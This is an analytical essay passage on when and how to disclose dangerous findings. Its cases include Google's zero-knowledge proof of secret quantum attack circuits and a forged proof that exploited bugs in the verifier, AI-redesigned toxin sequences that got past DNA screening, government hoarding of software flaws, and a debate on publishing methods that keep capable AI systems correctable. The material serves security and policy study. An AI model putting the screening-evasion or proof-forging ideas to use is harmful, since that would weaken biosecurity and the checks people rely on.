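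A commitment doesn't prove that a finding is real. The hashed file could contain nonsense, and nobody can tell until it is public. A dishonest forecaster could also commit to a hundred predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. Anthropic makes this easier to spot by leaving withdrawn commitments on the list, marked as such. But it takes the commitment dates from its own records, and some are earlier than the day it calculated the hash, so outsiders can be sure only that a file existed by the time its hash appeared in public.

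Publishing the hash of a short or predictable file can also reveal its contents. If a discoverer hashed only the name of the faulty program, a reader could hash the names of a few thousand popular programs and see which one matched. Discoverers usually prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it, then revealing the number along with the file.

Defenders learn nothing useful from a hash until the discoverer reveals the file. Its main benefit is that researchers who worry about credit can wait without losing it. Herbert Anderson, the graduate student who held back his thesis in 1940, could have proved his priority this way.

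### Zero-knowledge proofs

Defenders usually want to know now whether a claim is true. A zero-knowledge proof can convince them of it without revealing the evidence.

Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, which look identical to him, are different colours. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. When he shows them again, she says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. If she is right 20 times in a row, he is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know what colour either ball is.

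Computers can produce proofs of this kind about the result of running a program. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, by the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. Its user can prove that the program ran correctly and that the answer was 5. Readers can check the proof but can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. To use the method for a dangerous finding, the discoverer needs a program that can test whether the finding works. She runs the program on her finding and publishes a proof that the finding passed.

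### Google's secret circuits

In March 2026 researchers at Google Quantum AI used such a proof to hide the details of an attack on cryptocurrencies. The owner of a bitcoin holds a secret number, the private key, and uses it to calculate a public key that other people can see. No ordinary computer can reverse this calculation in a useful time. A large enough quantum computer could, and whoever ran it could then spend the owner's money, but nobody has built one that large.

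Owners and programmers need to know how large a machine the attack would take so they can judge how soon to replace the vulnerable cryptography. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic components of a quantum computer, would be enough, about a twentieth of the previous estimate. A fast machine that had done part of the work in advance could find a private key about nine minutes after the public key was revealed. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect the payment before it was recorded.

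The laboratory had previously published its quantum circuits, the exact sequences of operations for such an attack, but this time it withheld them. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Craig Gidney explains that about a year earlier he had found a much more efficient way to do the most computationally demanding step and had meant to publish it as usual, but met objections. He thought it unlikely that a machine able to run the attack would exist within a few years, but put the chance above 10%. If one did, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time, and publishing the circuits could help attackers more than defenders, so the laboratory settled on the proof as a compromise.

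Babbush and colleagues defend the compromise on two grounds. If people overestimate the resources the attack needs, they may put off a replacement that will take years, so the estimates have to be public. But a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on confidence, and an alarming figure without evidence could damage that confidence even if it were wrong. The proof was meant to supply that evidence. They also compare their decision to responsible disclosure, in which discoverers often wait longer to publish flaws that are hard to fix. In their public statement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) say they engaged with the US government but do not describe its advice, and they urge other teams to follow their example.

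The proof covers one repeated step of the attack, the addition of two points on an elliptic curve. A program simulated the secret circuit on 9,024 inputs, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and the Toffoli gates, the operations that take the most resources. Babbush and colleagues also published a hash of the circuit. The program generated the test inputs from the circuit itself, so the researchers could not pick easy ones.

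A circuit that gave wrong answers to one input in a thousand would pass all 9,024 tests with probability 0.999^9024, or about one in 8,300. Someone could cheat by making trivial changes to such a circuit, each of which would change the test inputs, until one version passed. They would gain little, because the attack only needs a circuit that is right on most inputs. A circuit that was wrong half the time would have no realistic chance of passing, however many versions they tried.

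The whole attack uses 28 of these additions. The circuit with the fewest gates uses about 2.1 million gates per addition, so outsiders could calculate that the attack needs about 64 million gates in all, including some overhead, which is within the published limit of 70 million.

### A forged proof and a rebuilt circuit

On 17 April Trail of Bits published a proof that seemed to show a better circuit than Google's, with fewer qubits, half as many operations and no Toffoli gates. Google's original checking software accepted the proof, and nobody could have distinguished it from a real breakthrough by examining it.

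The circuit was fake: bugs in the testing program had let Trail of Bits hide demanding operations from the count and use steps that are impossible on a quantum computer. Google fixed the program, and the record of the paper by Babbush and colleagues notes the correction in its second version. The bugs didn't affect the scientific claims. But for about two weeks, anyone who found them could have "proved" that cryptocurrencies were in far more danger than they were, and spread the panic that the proof was supposed to prevent. Trail of Bits concludes that these proofs don't remove the need for trust, because readers have to trust the software instead of the scientists' word. The company found the bugs only because Google had published the testing program in full.

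The secret lasted about two months. On 1 June Gidney congratulated André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, on being the first to match the hidden circuits. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) reports circuits that use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Like earlier researchers, Schrottenloher published the design and the code so that others could reproduce the result. He did not take up the arguments about secrecy.

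He had found the key ideas in the Google team's earlier papers. Multiplication uses more resources than any other part of the secret circuit, and the team had explained a more compact way to multiply a few months before, in a paper on a different algorithm. Gidney says they knew that anyone who read their papers could work out the rest. Others had already come close to guessing the method. Within days of the announcement, Marcel Tiepelt wrote in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), a thread on a cryptography mailing list, that the figures were "not so surprising" and probably came from optimisations like those in published work.

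### Was the secrecy worth it?

Gidney now says "We should just publish openly." He had expected the secret to come out within the year even without the earlier papers. His first reason is that withholding a solution draws attention to it. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he thinks wide publicity could bring a hundred times as many people to one of its problems. The Google paper had already led people to start organising a public contest to improve this step. His second reason is that people solve a problem more easily once they know it has a solution. He recalls the student George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. Lastly, criminals and governments learn from a proof who has the secret, and so whom to threaten.

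The first two reasons explain why a secret may not last, but they don't show that open publication is safer. An attacker who has to spend two months rebuilding a circuit is still worse off than one who can download it. The delay protected almost nobody here, because no attacker had a machine to run the circuit on. The secret would have been useful only if it had lasted until such machines existed or until people had replaced the old cryptography, which Google aims to do in its own systems by 2029. The decision to withhold the circuits failed by that standard, though Google's reasons for publishing the estimates still hold.

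Coercion is a more serious problem. It hardly mattered here because the machines needed for the attack don't exist yet, which is also why the secrecy did not help. But Gidney says that if they did exist, it would be "idiotic" to announce that only you knew how to drastically reduce the resources an attack needs. Open publication would then be even worse for the victims, since every attacker could use the method at once, so his argument would favour a confidential report or silence. His advice to publish openly applies while the attack is still years away.

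Openness has a drawback even then. Trail of Bits points out that researchers find it easier to improve on work they can read in detail. That is usually a benefit, but in this case the improvements reduce the resources an attack needs. In July, *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) described Schrottenloher's design as explicit and reproducible, and looked for ways to make the attack run on a smaller machine. Defenders also learn from such work how much time they have left.

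Security teams did gain something from the circuits being public. Marin Ivezic, a consultant on quantum security, had defended the proof on the mailing list in April. After Schrottenloher's paper appeared, he argued in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) that security teams could now trust the figures because anyone could test the code. The proof had given them somewhat less assurance, since experts broke it in two weeks and Google needed a new version to repair it.

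Google could have learned most of this before it published. Its researchers only had to ask what a competent outsider would try first after reading their earlier papers and hearing that a more efficient circuit existed.

### Access for vetted researchers

Some people outside the original team need the details, for example to repeat an experiment or build a better defence. The discoverer can give these people access and refuse everyone else.

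Microsoft and its partners disclosed only part of what they had found about a weakness in the checks on artificial DNA. Companies that make DNA to order use software to look for sequences that code for known toxins. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, with the biochemist David Baker, used AI to redesign a toxin so that its sequence looked different. They sent the redesigned sequences to four DNA companies, and almost all passed the checks, according to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them against distributing their paper.

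Microsoft Research says that thousands of redesigned sequences got past the screening software used by DNA companies. Its team first told the people who could fix the problem. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to improve the software. The team published in *Science* in October 2025, after the companies had widely adopted the changes.

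Before publishing, the team asked government agencies and outside experts how much to reveal. Some wanted everything published so that the work could be reproduced, while others wanted restraint. The team published the paper and deposited the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, which sorts the material by how dangerous it is. Researchers who want access must give their name, employer and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. The rules allow the material to be released if the danger passes, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

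Those last provisions address a weakness in Google's approach, which set no date or condition for releasing the circuits. Trail of Bits similarly argues that a zero-knowledge proof can show that a repair is urgent but can't replace eventual publication, because defenders learn from the details.

Vetting has its own risks. Any approved reader might leak the material, so each approval makes a leak more likely. A committee can also approve the wrong person or turn away capable scientists who lack a well-known employer.

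In this case, the repair probably protects people more than the vetting does. The paper made public that AI can disguise a toxin from screening software, and the design tools are publicly available, so a skilled reader could probably repeat much of the work. But that reader can no longer count on the DNA companies still using the old software. Withholding the data would matter far more if the team had published before the repair.

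Other organisations want to control the design tools as well as the data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a proposal from NTI|bio, a biosecurity programme, to base access to biological AI tools on how risky each tool is. This would not protect people from tools that developers had already released to everybody.

### When the missing part stays missing

Partial disclosure works when the danger lies in the details and attackers would find those details hard to reconstruct. The danger of Google's circuits lay in their details, but those details were not hard to reconstruct. With an idea hazard, the warning itself reveals the dangerous part, so partial disclosure is safe only while acting on the idea is too difficult or expensive, as it currently is with mirror bacteria.

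The biologist has fewer options than Google had. No program can test whether her method would start a pandemic, so she can't produce a zero-knowledge proof. A hash would establish the date of her discovery but would not help anyone prepare. If she published a general warning under her own name, readers would search her earlier papers for clues, and some might try to make her tell them the rest.

She could tell a health agency only part of what she knows. She might explain how quickly the disease would spread and what kind of vaccine or monitoring could limit it, and offer to show the method to one official if the agency doubts her. Most people working on the defence would then not learn how to carry out the attack, so a leak from one of them would do less harm.

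## When the authorities do not share the discoverer's values

In the biologist's case, the health agency wants nearly the same thing as she does, but other discoverers can't count on that. Randall's fourth premise was that authorities able to limit a harm don't share the discoverer's values. Such an authority may neglect the finding because it has other priorities, or keep it secret and leave the problem unfixed in case the finding proves useful. It may use the finding against somebody, or punish the discoverer for what she found or for telling someone else first.

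When a fixable flaw goes unrepaired, people are equally exposed whether the authority neglected it or kept it for its own use. Publicity may embarrass a neglectful agency into acting. But an agency that wants to exploit the flaw loses that ability once it is fixed, so it has a reason to classify the finding or ask a court to stop publication.

Even so, telling an authority that hoards the finding can be better than telling nobody. Suppose the authority keeps a fixable finding for five years and then tells the maker, who needs six months to fix it. Expected exposure is 2.8 years, compared with 3.7 under permanent silence. Silence does better only if the authority hoards the finding for more than about six years. But these figures leave out any harm the authority does with the finding.

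Punishing a discoverer also endangers other people indirectly, because other discoverers hear about it and may stay silent. If fear silenced half of the people with fixable findings, and the rest told a reliable recipient, average exposure would rise from 0.036 years to 1.86 years.

### When the recipient might use the finding

Suppose the recipient of a fixable finding arranges the repair on time but, with probability u, also exploits the finding. Let x be the resulting harm in exposure-years, so that x = 2 means as much harm as ordinary attackers would do in two years. Telling the recipient then has an expected cost of

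0.036 + ux.

Publishing has a loss of 0.2, so it is better than telling the recipient once ux exceeds 0.164. If x is 2, that happens when u is above 8%. Silence has a loss of 3.68, so it is better than telling the recipient only once ux exceeds 3.64, which is impossible if x is 2. Even if ux were that high, publishing would be better than silence. Distrust of an authority is therefore seldom a good reason to keep quiet about a problem that somebody else could fix.

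The 8% figure applies when a fix is certain. If a fix is less certain, publishing is riskier, so the discoverer should tolerate a less trustworthy recipient. The table gives the value of u above which publishing is better than telling the recipient.

| Harm if the recipient exploits the finding | Fix certain | Fix 95% likely | Fix 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 exposure-years | 33% | 63% | 93% |
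| 2 exposure-years | 8% | 16% | 23% |
| 10 exposure-years | 1.6% | 3.1% | 4.6% |

A publication deadline also limits what a hostile authority can do. Suppose the authority starts exploiting the finding at once, does as much damage as ordinary attackers would, and blocks the repair. If the discoverer publishes after six months and the fix takes another ten weeks, exposure lasts 0.7 years. In that case, publishing on the first day would be better only if u was above about 25%. The deadline works only if the authority can't stop the discoverer from publishing.

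When one attack is enough to cause the whole harm, the discoverer's choice is between telling the recipient and staying silent. On the earlier figures, attackers have a 63% chance of learning a fixable finding if she stays silent and a 14% chance if she tells the recipient. If she tells the recipient, there is also a chance, u, that the recipient attacks. Silence is better if u exceeds 57%.

For an unfixable finding, silence was already better than telling the recipient, and any chance of exploitation only strengthens the case for it.

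### Why warnings lose precision

A discoverer who distrusts an authority may find that the authority distrusts her too. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who advises a receiver with different aims. Messages don't directly affect either party's payoff, and the receiver can't check them. In equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range contains the truth. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

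Suppose the severity of a finding, m, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The agency chooses an effort y and wants it to equal m, so its loss is (y − m)². The discoverer is more worried and wants an effort of m + b, where b is her bias, the extra effort she would like at every level of severity. Her loss is therefore (y − m − b)².

Suppose b is 0.1. If the agency believed exact figures, she would report 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. The agency would expect this and subtract 0.1, so she would exaggerate further, and soon no exact figure would be credible.

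She can still tell the agency something by using just two words. Suppose she says "low" when the severity is below a cutoff c and "high" when it is above. The agency responds with the average severity for each word, which is c/2 or (1 + c)/2. At the cutoff she has to be indifferent between the two responses, so the effort she wants must lie halfway between them:

c + b = ½[c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b.

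When b is 0.1, the cutoff between "low" and "high" is 0.3, and the agency responds to a report of "low" with an effort of 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. A discoverer whose finding has a severity of 0.2 wants an effort of 0.3. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she truthfully reports "low". She would be tempted to exaggerate slightly, but her only other option is to report "high", which would lead to much more effort than she wants.

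Three ranges are possible only if b is below 1/12. If b is 0.25 or more, the cutoff falls to zero and she can convey nothing. This leaves both sides worse off, because the agency makes the same effort for a severity of 0.35 as for one of 0.95. Crawford and Sobel show that, under further assumptions, communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

Evidence that the agency can check changes this. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with one that Grossman and Milgrom each introduced in 1981, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. Someone with a very severe finding will then prove it. The agency infers that anyone who offers no proof has something milder, so the person with the next most severe finding gains by proving hers too. This continues down the scale until almost everyone reveals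 the truth. This result depends on the agency knowing that the discoverer could prove her claim.

The most convincing proof of a dangerous method may be the method itself. A discoverer who distrusts an agency may therefore have to choose between a warning that conveys little and evidence that the agency could use as a weapon. She can sometimes avoid this choice by showing the evidence to a specialist both sides trust, who then tells the agency only how serious the danger is.

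An agency that wants a flaw left unrepaired may claim that a repair is under way or that none is possible, so the discoverer should ask for something she can check, such as a tested patch.

### The flaw behind EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign computers and helps protect American ones. A secret flaw in Microsoft's Windows makes the spying easier and the protection harder. The NSA built a tool called EternalBlue around such a flaw and used it for more than five years. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) quotes a Washington Post report in which former employees recalled marvelling at the tool's power and the havoc it could cause if it got loose. Some officials discussed whether to tell Microsoft about the flaw. The Daily Herald's version of the Post story, *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, quotes one former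 employee who called the intelligence the tool produced "unreal".

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole the tool. As Goodin recounts in *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft*, the NSA then warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017, but the officials did not tell the public how severe the flaw was. The thieves published the tool a month later, and the WannaCry attackers used it in May.

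Security experts cited by Fortune (2017) called the NSA's warning to Microsoft responsible disclosure. They said the thieves and the users who hadn't installed the patch were more directly responsible for WannaCry than the NSA was. That is fair for the last few months, but it doesn't justify the NSA's silence in the years before. If the NSA had told Microsoft earlier, owners would have had years to replace or update old machines, although some would probably have left them vulnerable anyway.

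This case is evidence that the NSA hoarded a flaw, not that it betrayed a discoverer. As far as anyone has shown, no outsider had reported the flaw to the agency in confidence. The case also shows that a hoarder has to guard a secret for as long as it keeps it, and that officials who fully understood the danger still decided to take the risk.

### How the American government decides which flaws to keep

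Since 2010 the American government has had a formal procedure for these decisions. Michael Daniel, a former White House adviser, told Zetter Zero Day, for *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, that in the early years only the NSA was reviewing the software flaws it had found, and not in the way the rules required.

*Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) contains the government's current public rules for disclosing security flaws. When an agency finds a flaw the product's maker doesn't know about, it submits the flaw with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. Other agencies have five business days to respond, and a board votes if they can't agree. The board includes the NSA and the CIA, but also the departments of the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security. It should disclose a flaw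 unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it, and each year it reviews the flaws it has kept secret.

Many of the board's questions resemble those in the exposure model. The board asks how likely attackers are to find the flaw, whether the maker will produce a patch, and how many systems will never receive it. It also asks how useful the flaw is for spying, military operations and police work. A discoverer who cares only about protecting users doesn't count that benefit, so she and the board may agree on every fact and still decide differently. According to the policy, using a flaw is sometimes the only way to discover a much bigger threat. This argument is serious, but outsiders can't judge how often it holds because the evidence is secret.

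Officials have claimed that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. Without the underlying counts, this claim is the kind of uncheckable message that Crawford and Sobel describe. In 2015, a former White House official said the NSA had probably used many of those flaws before disclosing them (Lincoln Daily News). But the researcher Jason Healey estimated that the NSA was holding only dozens of flaws, while most of his audience had guessed hundreds (Fortune, 2016).

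The first official count is the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from the ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies. It lists 39 flaws disclosed in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which were reconsiderations from earlier years. It gives no figure for flaws the board kept, and the agencies don't record how many of the 39 were patched. If the 90% rate still held, the board kept about four. But the board doesn't review flaws that an agency bought under a confidentiality agreement. Zetter Zero Day points out that a new administration can change the policy, because most of it isn't law.

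The board doesn't rule on flaws that security researchers find and that are due for rapid disclosure. It also considers only flaws that aren't publicly known, and the policy treats a flaw as publicly known once the product's maker is aware of it. An outside discoverer should therefore tell the maker before any agency, or at the same time, and say that she plans to publish soon. An agency could still use the flaw until the patch arrives, but it would have less time.

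### China's reporting rule and Log4Shell

Three Chinese government bodies published regulations on software flaws in July 2021, which took effect that September (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023, *Sleight of hand*). Accounts differ on who must report flaws. According to Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, every newly discovered flaw must be reported to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, and nobody may disclose it to foreign entities. The South China Morning Post describes a narrower duty that requires Chinese companies to report flaws in their own software. The ban on telling foreigners does not apply to telling the maker of the faulty product.

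In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to record their activity. The flaw became known as Log4Shell. Chen reported it on 24 November to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. China's industry ministry heard of it from somebody else on 9 December, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. Reuters reported on 22 December, in *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* (2021), that regulators had suspended an information-sharing partnership with the company. The suspension was for six months. Alibaba Cloud said it hadn't at first realised how severe the flaw was and had failed to share the information in time.

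Chen had done well by the usual standards of responsible disclosure. Asia Financial quotes an American computer scientist who praised him for telling the developers privately, which let them release a patch by 6 December, several days before the flaw became public. If he had reported the flaw to the ministry within two days, officials would have known about it for ten days before there was a patch.

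Those ten days matter if the state uses the flaws it receives in attacks. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) says that China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service, does this. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’* reports a similar finding by the Atlantic Council, an American research institute. Both sources come from a rival country, and outsiders can't easily trace an attack to a particular vulnerability report. Still, a discoverer should assign a higher u to a state that collects unpatched flaws and runs hacking operations than to one that does neither.

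The penalty was mild, since Alibaba Cloud lost a partnership and there were no reports that Chen went to prison. Its main effect was probably on other engineers in China, who learned that reporting a flaw only to the software's maker could get their employer into trouble.

### Who has to report to a state in 2026

Government reporting requirements fall mostly on companies rather than on independent discoverers. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices. Its reporting requirements were due to start on 11 September 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin on disclosure policy. In July, the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the United States has set up for flaws that AI models find. Participation is voluntary, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

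| Place | Who reports | What and when |
|---|---|---|
| China | Makers, or on some accounts anyone who finds a flaw | New flaws, within two days |
| European Union | Makers | Flaws under active attack: a warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix |
| United States (Gold Eagle) | Anyone who chooses to | No deadline |

The European duty is less worrying than the Chinese one because it covers only flaws that attackers already know about. But some of those flaws will still be unpatched when the maker sends its first warning, and any official who reads the warning could leak it to other attackers.

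A discoverer who reports to a maker may therefore be reporting to a state as well. If the maker is in China, she should assume that the ministry will hear about the flaw within two days. If she uses Gold Eagle, her report goes to a body that includes the director of the NSA under the executive order that created it (Steptoe, 2026). The NSA can help validate flaws and has good reasons to protect American systems, but it could also exploit what it learns.

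Researchers also risk punishment in countries where nobody has to report a discovery. In July 2026 the NSA and agencies from several countries advised software makers to promise to treat good-faith research as authorised. *Policy Pulse* points out that this advice didn't change the American or British laws under which researchers could be prosecuted. The American law that shields companies from some liability for sharing security information was due to expire on 30 September 2026, so a discoverer at a company should check whether the law is still in force before relying on it.

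### What the atomic scientists did

In August 1939, a few months after his attempt to stop publication on fission had failed, Szilard helped draft a letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. Szilard wanted the American government to act, and eventually it did. By the spring of 1945 Germany was beaten, and the government was preparing to use the bomb on Japan. In July Szilard organised a petition asking the president not to use it unless Japan had first refused public terms of surrender. Seventy scientists signed the petition, but it did not reach the president before the attacks.

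Szilard's values and the government's seemed close in 1939. A discoverer who estimates u when she reports should recognize that new officials or a new war could change it, because she can't take the information back.

Other scientists on the project also tried to change the government's mind from inside. In June 1945 seven of them in Chicago, chaired by James Franck, signed the Franck Report. They argued that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that international control of the weapon required. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. A panel of four senior physicists, including Fermi, replied that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The Franck group obeyed the secrecy rules, and the public read the report only in 1946.

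In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed to Churchill and Roosevelt that, before using the atomic bomb, they tell the Soviet Union that the project existed, but not how to build the bomb. He hoped this would make an agreement on control possible. Churchill was hostile. The proposal brought Bohr under suspicion, and in September the two leaders agreed to keep the secret and to have someone look into his activities to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

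Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, contacted Soviet agents in New York on his own initiative late in 1944 and began to give them information about the plutonium bomb. He later said he had feared what an American monopoly on the bomb might lead to. Klaus Fuchs, another physicist on the project, was independently passing similar secrets to the Soviets. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design. The FBI questioned Hall but never charged him.

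Hall gave the design to Stalin's government, whose aims he was even less able to check than his own government's, and he did it without the consent of anyone who would live with the result. His defenders can argue that the Soviet bomb deterred an American nuclear attack, but nobody can test that claim. Szilard, Franck's group and Bohr all failed to change the policy they objected to, but unlike Hall, they left open the possibility that they were wrong.

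### When the likely users are the ones the discoverer distrusts

In software, the people who fix a flaw are usually different from the people who would exploit it. *Should you publish solutions to corrigibility?*, a January 2025 LessWrong question, concerns a discovery that the same people could use to prevent harm or to cause it. A corrigible AI system lets the people in charge of it correct it or shut it down. A reliable way to build one could prevent a very capable system from escaping human control, but it would also give that control to whoever owned the system, such as a company or a dictator. The questioner thought that publishing could do good or harm, depending on the owner's values, and that nobody knew who the owner would be.

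Several people replied that the discoverer should publish. They expected companies to build such systems with or without a way to control them, so withholding a control method would only make an uncontrolled system more likely. One compared current AI policy to a crowded room in which people fight over who holds a bomb, and said that defusing the bomb matters more than keeping it from someone you dislike. The same person conceded that publishing would be bad if it were easier to build AI that worked for everyone than AI that obeyed one person.

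*Possible responses to discovering a possible infohazard*, a reply inspired by MadHatter's post, suggests responsible disclosure to a group that the discoverer chooses. If the group decides that the solution doesn't work, she publishes it. If it does work, she plans the next steps with them, but by default still publishes after a reasonable delay.

A group like this could catch a mistaken solution, which is useful because people are often too optimistic about their own ideas. But it can't remove the dilemma, because publishing after a delay still gives the method to the people she distrusts. The delay helps only if somebody uses it, for example to set up outside supervision of whoever would control the system.

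The decision depends on how she compares two disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing would reduce the chance of an uncontrolled system destroying humanity by ten percentage points and raise the chance of a permanent tyranny by five. She should publish unless she thinks the tyranny would be more than twice as bad as extinction. This trade-off between extinction and enormous suffering was one of the considerations in the discussion, and people with the same estimates could disagree about it.

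### The discoverer may be the one who is wrong

The estimate of u assumes that the discoverer can recognise a misuse. But a fanatic would also conclude, correctly, that the authorities don't share his values, so an outsider may learn more about the discoverer from her distrust than about the authorities. An elected government at least answers to voters and courts, while a lone discoverer answers to nobody for what she publishes.

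This objection applies to companies too. Anthropic decided for itself who would get access to Mythos Preview, an AI model that is very good at finding software flaws. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that such decisions should not be left to one company, because it will miss some flaws and the people harmed as a result, such as hospital patients, had no say. CEPA, a policy institute, also asks who should decide whether, when and to whom to disclose flaws when a private company controls the model that finds them. If a large company with a security team lacks the standing to decide alone, a single researcher has even less.

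An agency that disagrees with the discoverer may still want what she wants and know something she doesn't. For example, it may be using the flaw to watch a group that is preparing an attack. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* defends the American procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose as a good one for a critical function, even after the Shadow Brokers' leak. A discoverer who treats every flaw the government keeps secret as a betrayal gives no weight to the benefits of intelligence.

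An authority whose aims she dislikes may also want to prevent this particular harm. OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* recounts that in 2020 the NSA found a severe flaw in Windows and told Microsoft, though the article expresses doubt that the wider procedure works well. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the bias that matters is how far she and the authority differ over this one decision. The biologist may disagree with her government about taxes, policing and war, but its officials also have reason to prevent a pandemic, since they could die in one.

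That is the best reason for her to trust a health agency, and I would not extend it to every part of every state.

The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, even though a pandemic would also have threatened its own citizens.

The discoverer can test her distrust by asking what the authority would gain from exploiting this finding, and whether it has done anything similar before. She can also ask whether she would give the finding to the same agency under a government she had voted for. If she would, her objection is to the politicians, who may have no part in handling the finding. The principle of conformity suggests that if other people in her position have trusted the authority, she should want unusually good evidence before going around it.

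### Choosing among recipients

For most software flaws, the maker is a better recipient than the state. It can fix the flaw and gains nothing from attacks on its own customers, so u is low. Its usual failing is neglect, which a deadline can limit. The discoverer should still find out which governments the maker has to inform, and how quickly.

If there is no maker to tell, or the maker won't act, the discoverer can look for an authority whose only job is defence. In *Hacking Team, Computer Vulnerabilities, and the NSA*, Schneier recalls his proposal to break up the NSA so that the same agency would not have to choose between attack and defence. Until a government separates the two, a report to those who work on defence may reach those who work on attack. An authority in another country may have better aims, but telling it can be a serious crime, and she usually knows even less about how it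 would behave.

Telling several authorities at once protects against neglect. Suppose each of two authorities has a 90% chance of acting on a fixable finding, either can bring about the fix, and there is no deadline. Telling both instead of one cuts expected exposure from 0.72 years to 0.14, even though the leak rate doubles. It also makes hoarding less attractive, since neither authority can rely on the other to keep the flaw open. But if each has a 5% chance of exploiting the finding, with x at 2, expected exposure rises to 0.82 years for telling one and 0.33 for telling both, and publishing at once would do less harm than either. If the finding is unfixable, telling a second authority only makes a leak more likely.

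An intermediary can hide the discoverer's name, check her evidence and vouch for it, which makes it less likely that she will be punished or disbelieved. But she has to trust one more person with the secret, and the intermediary may be less independent than it looks. For example, anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University helps to run. Cybersecurity Dive describes VINCE as the core of Gold Eagle, which the US government operates in partnership with the university. A discoverer who wants to keep a finding from American agencies would do better with a lawyer or a coordinator outside the United States, if the law allows it.

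Publication is still the right response when an authority hoards or exploits a fixable finding and nothing else will persuade it to change course. The biologist should not publish, because she would be giving her method to everyone to keep it from one authority. If she distrusts the health agency, she can ask an intermediary to find out who would read her report and whether the military would receive a copy. If the answers are bad, she should keep the method to herself and tell the agency only what it needs to prepare a defence.
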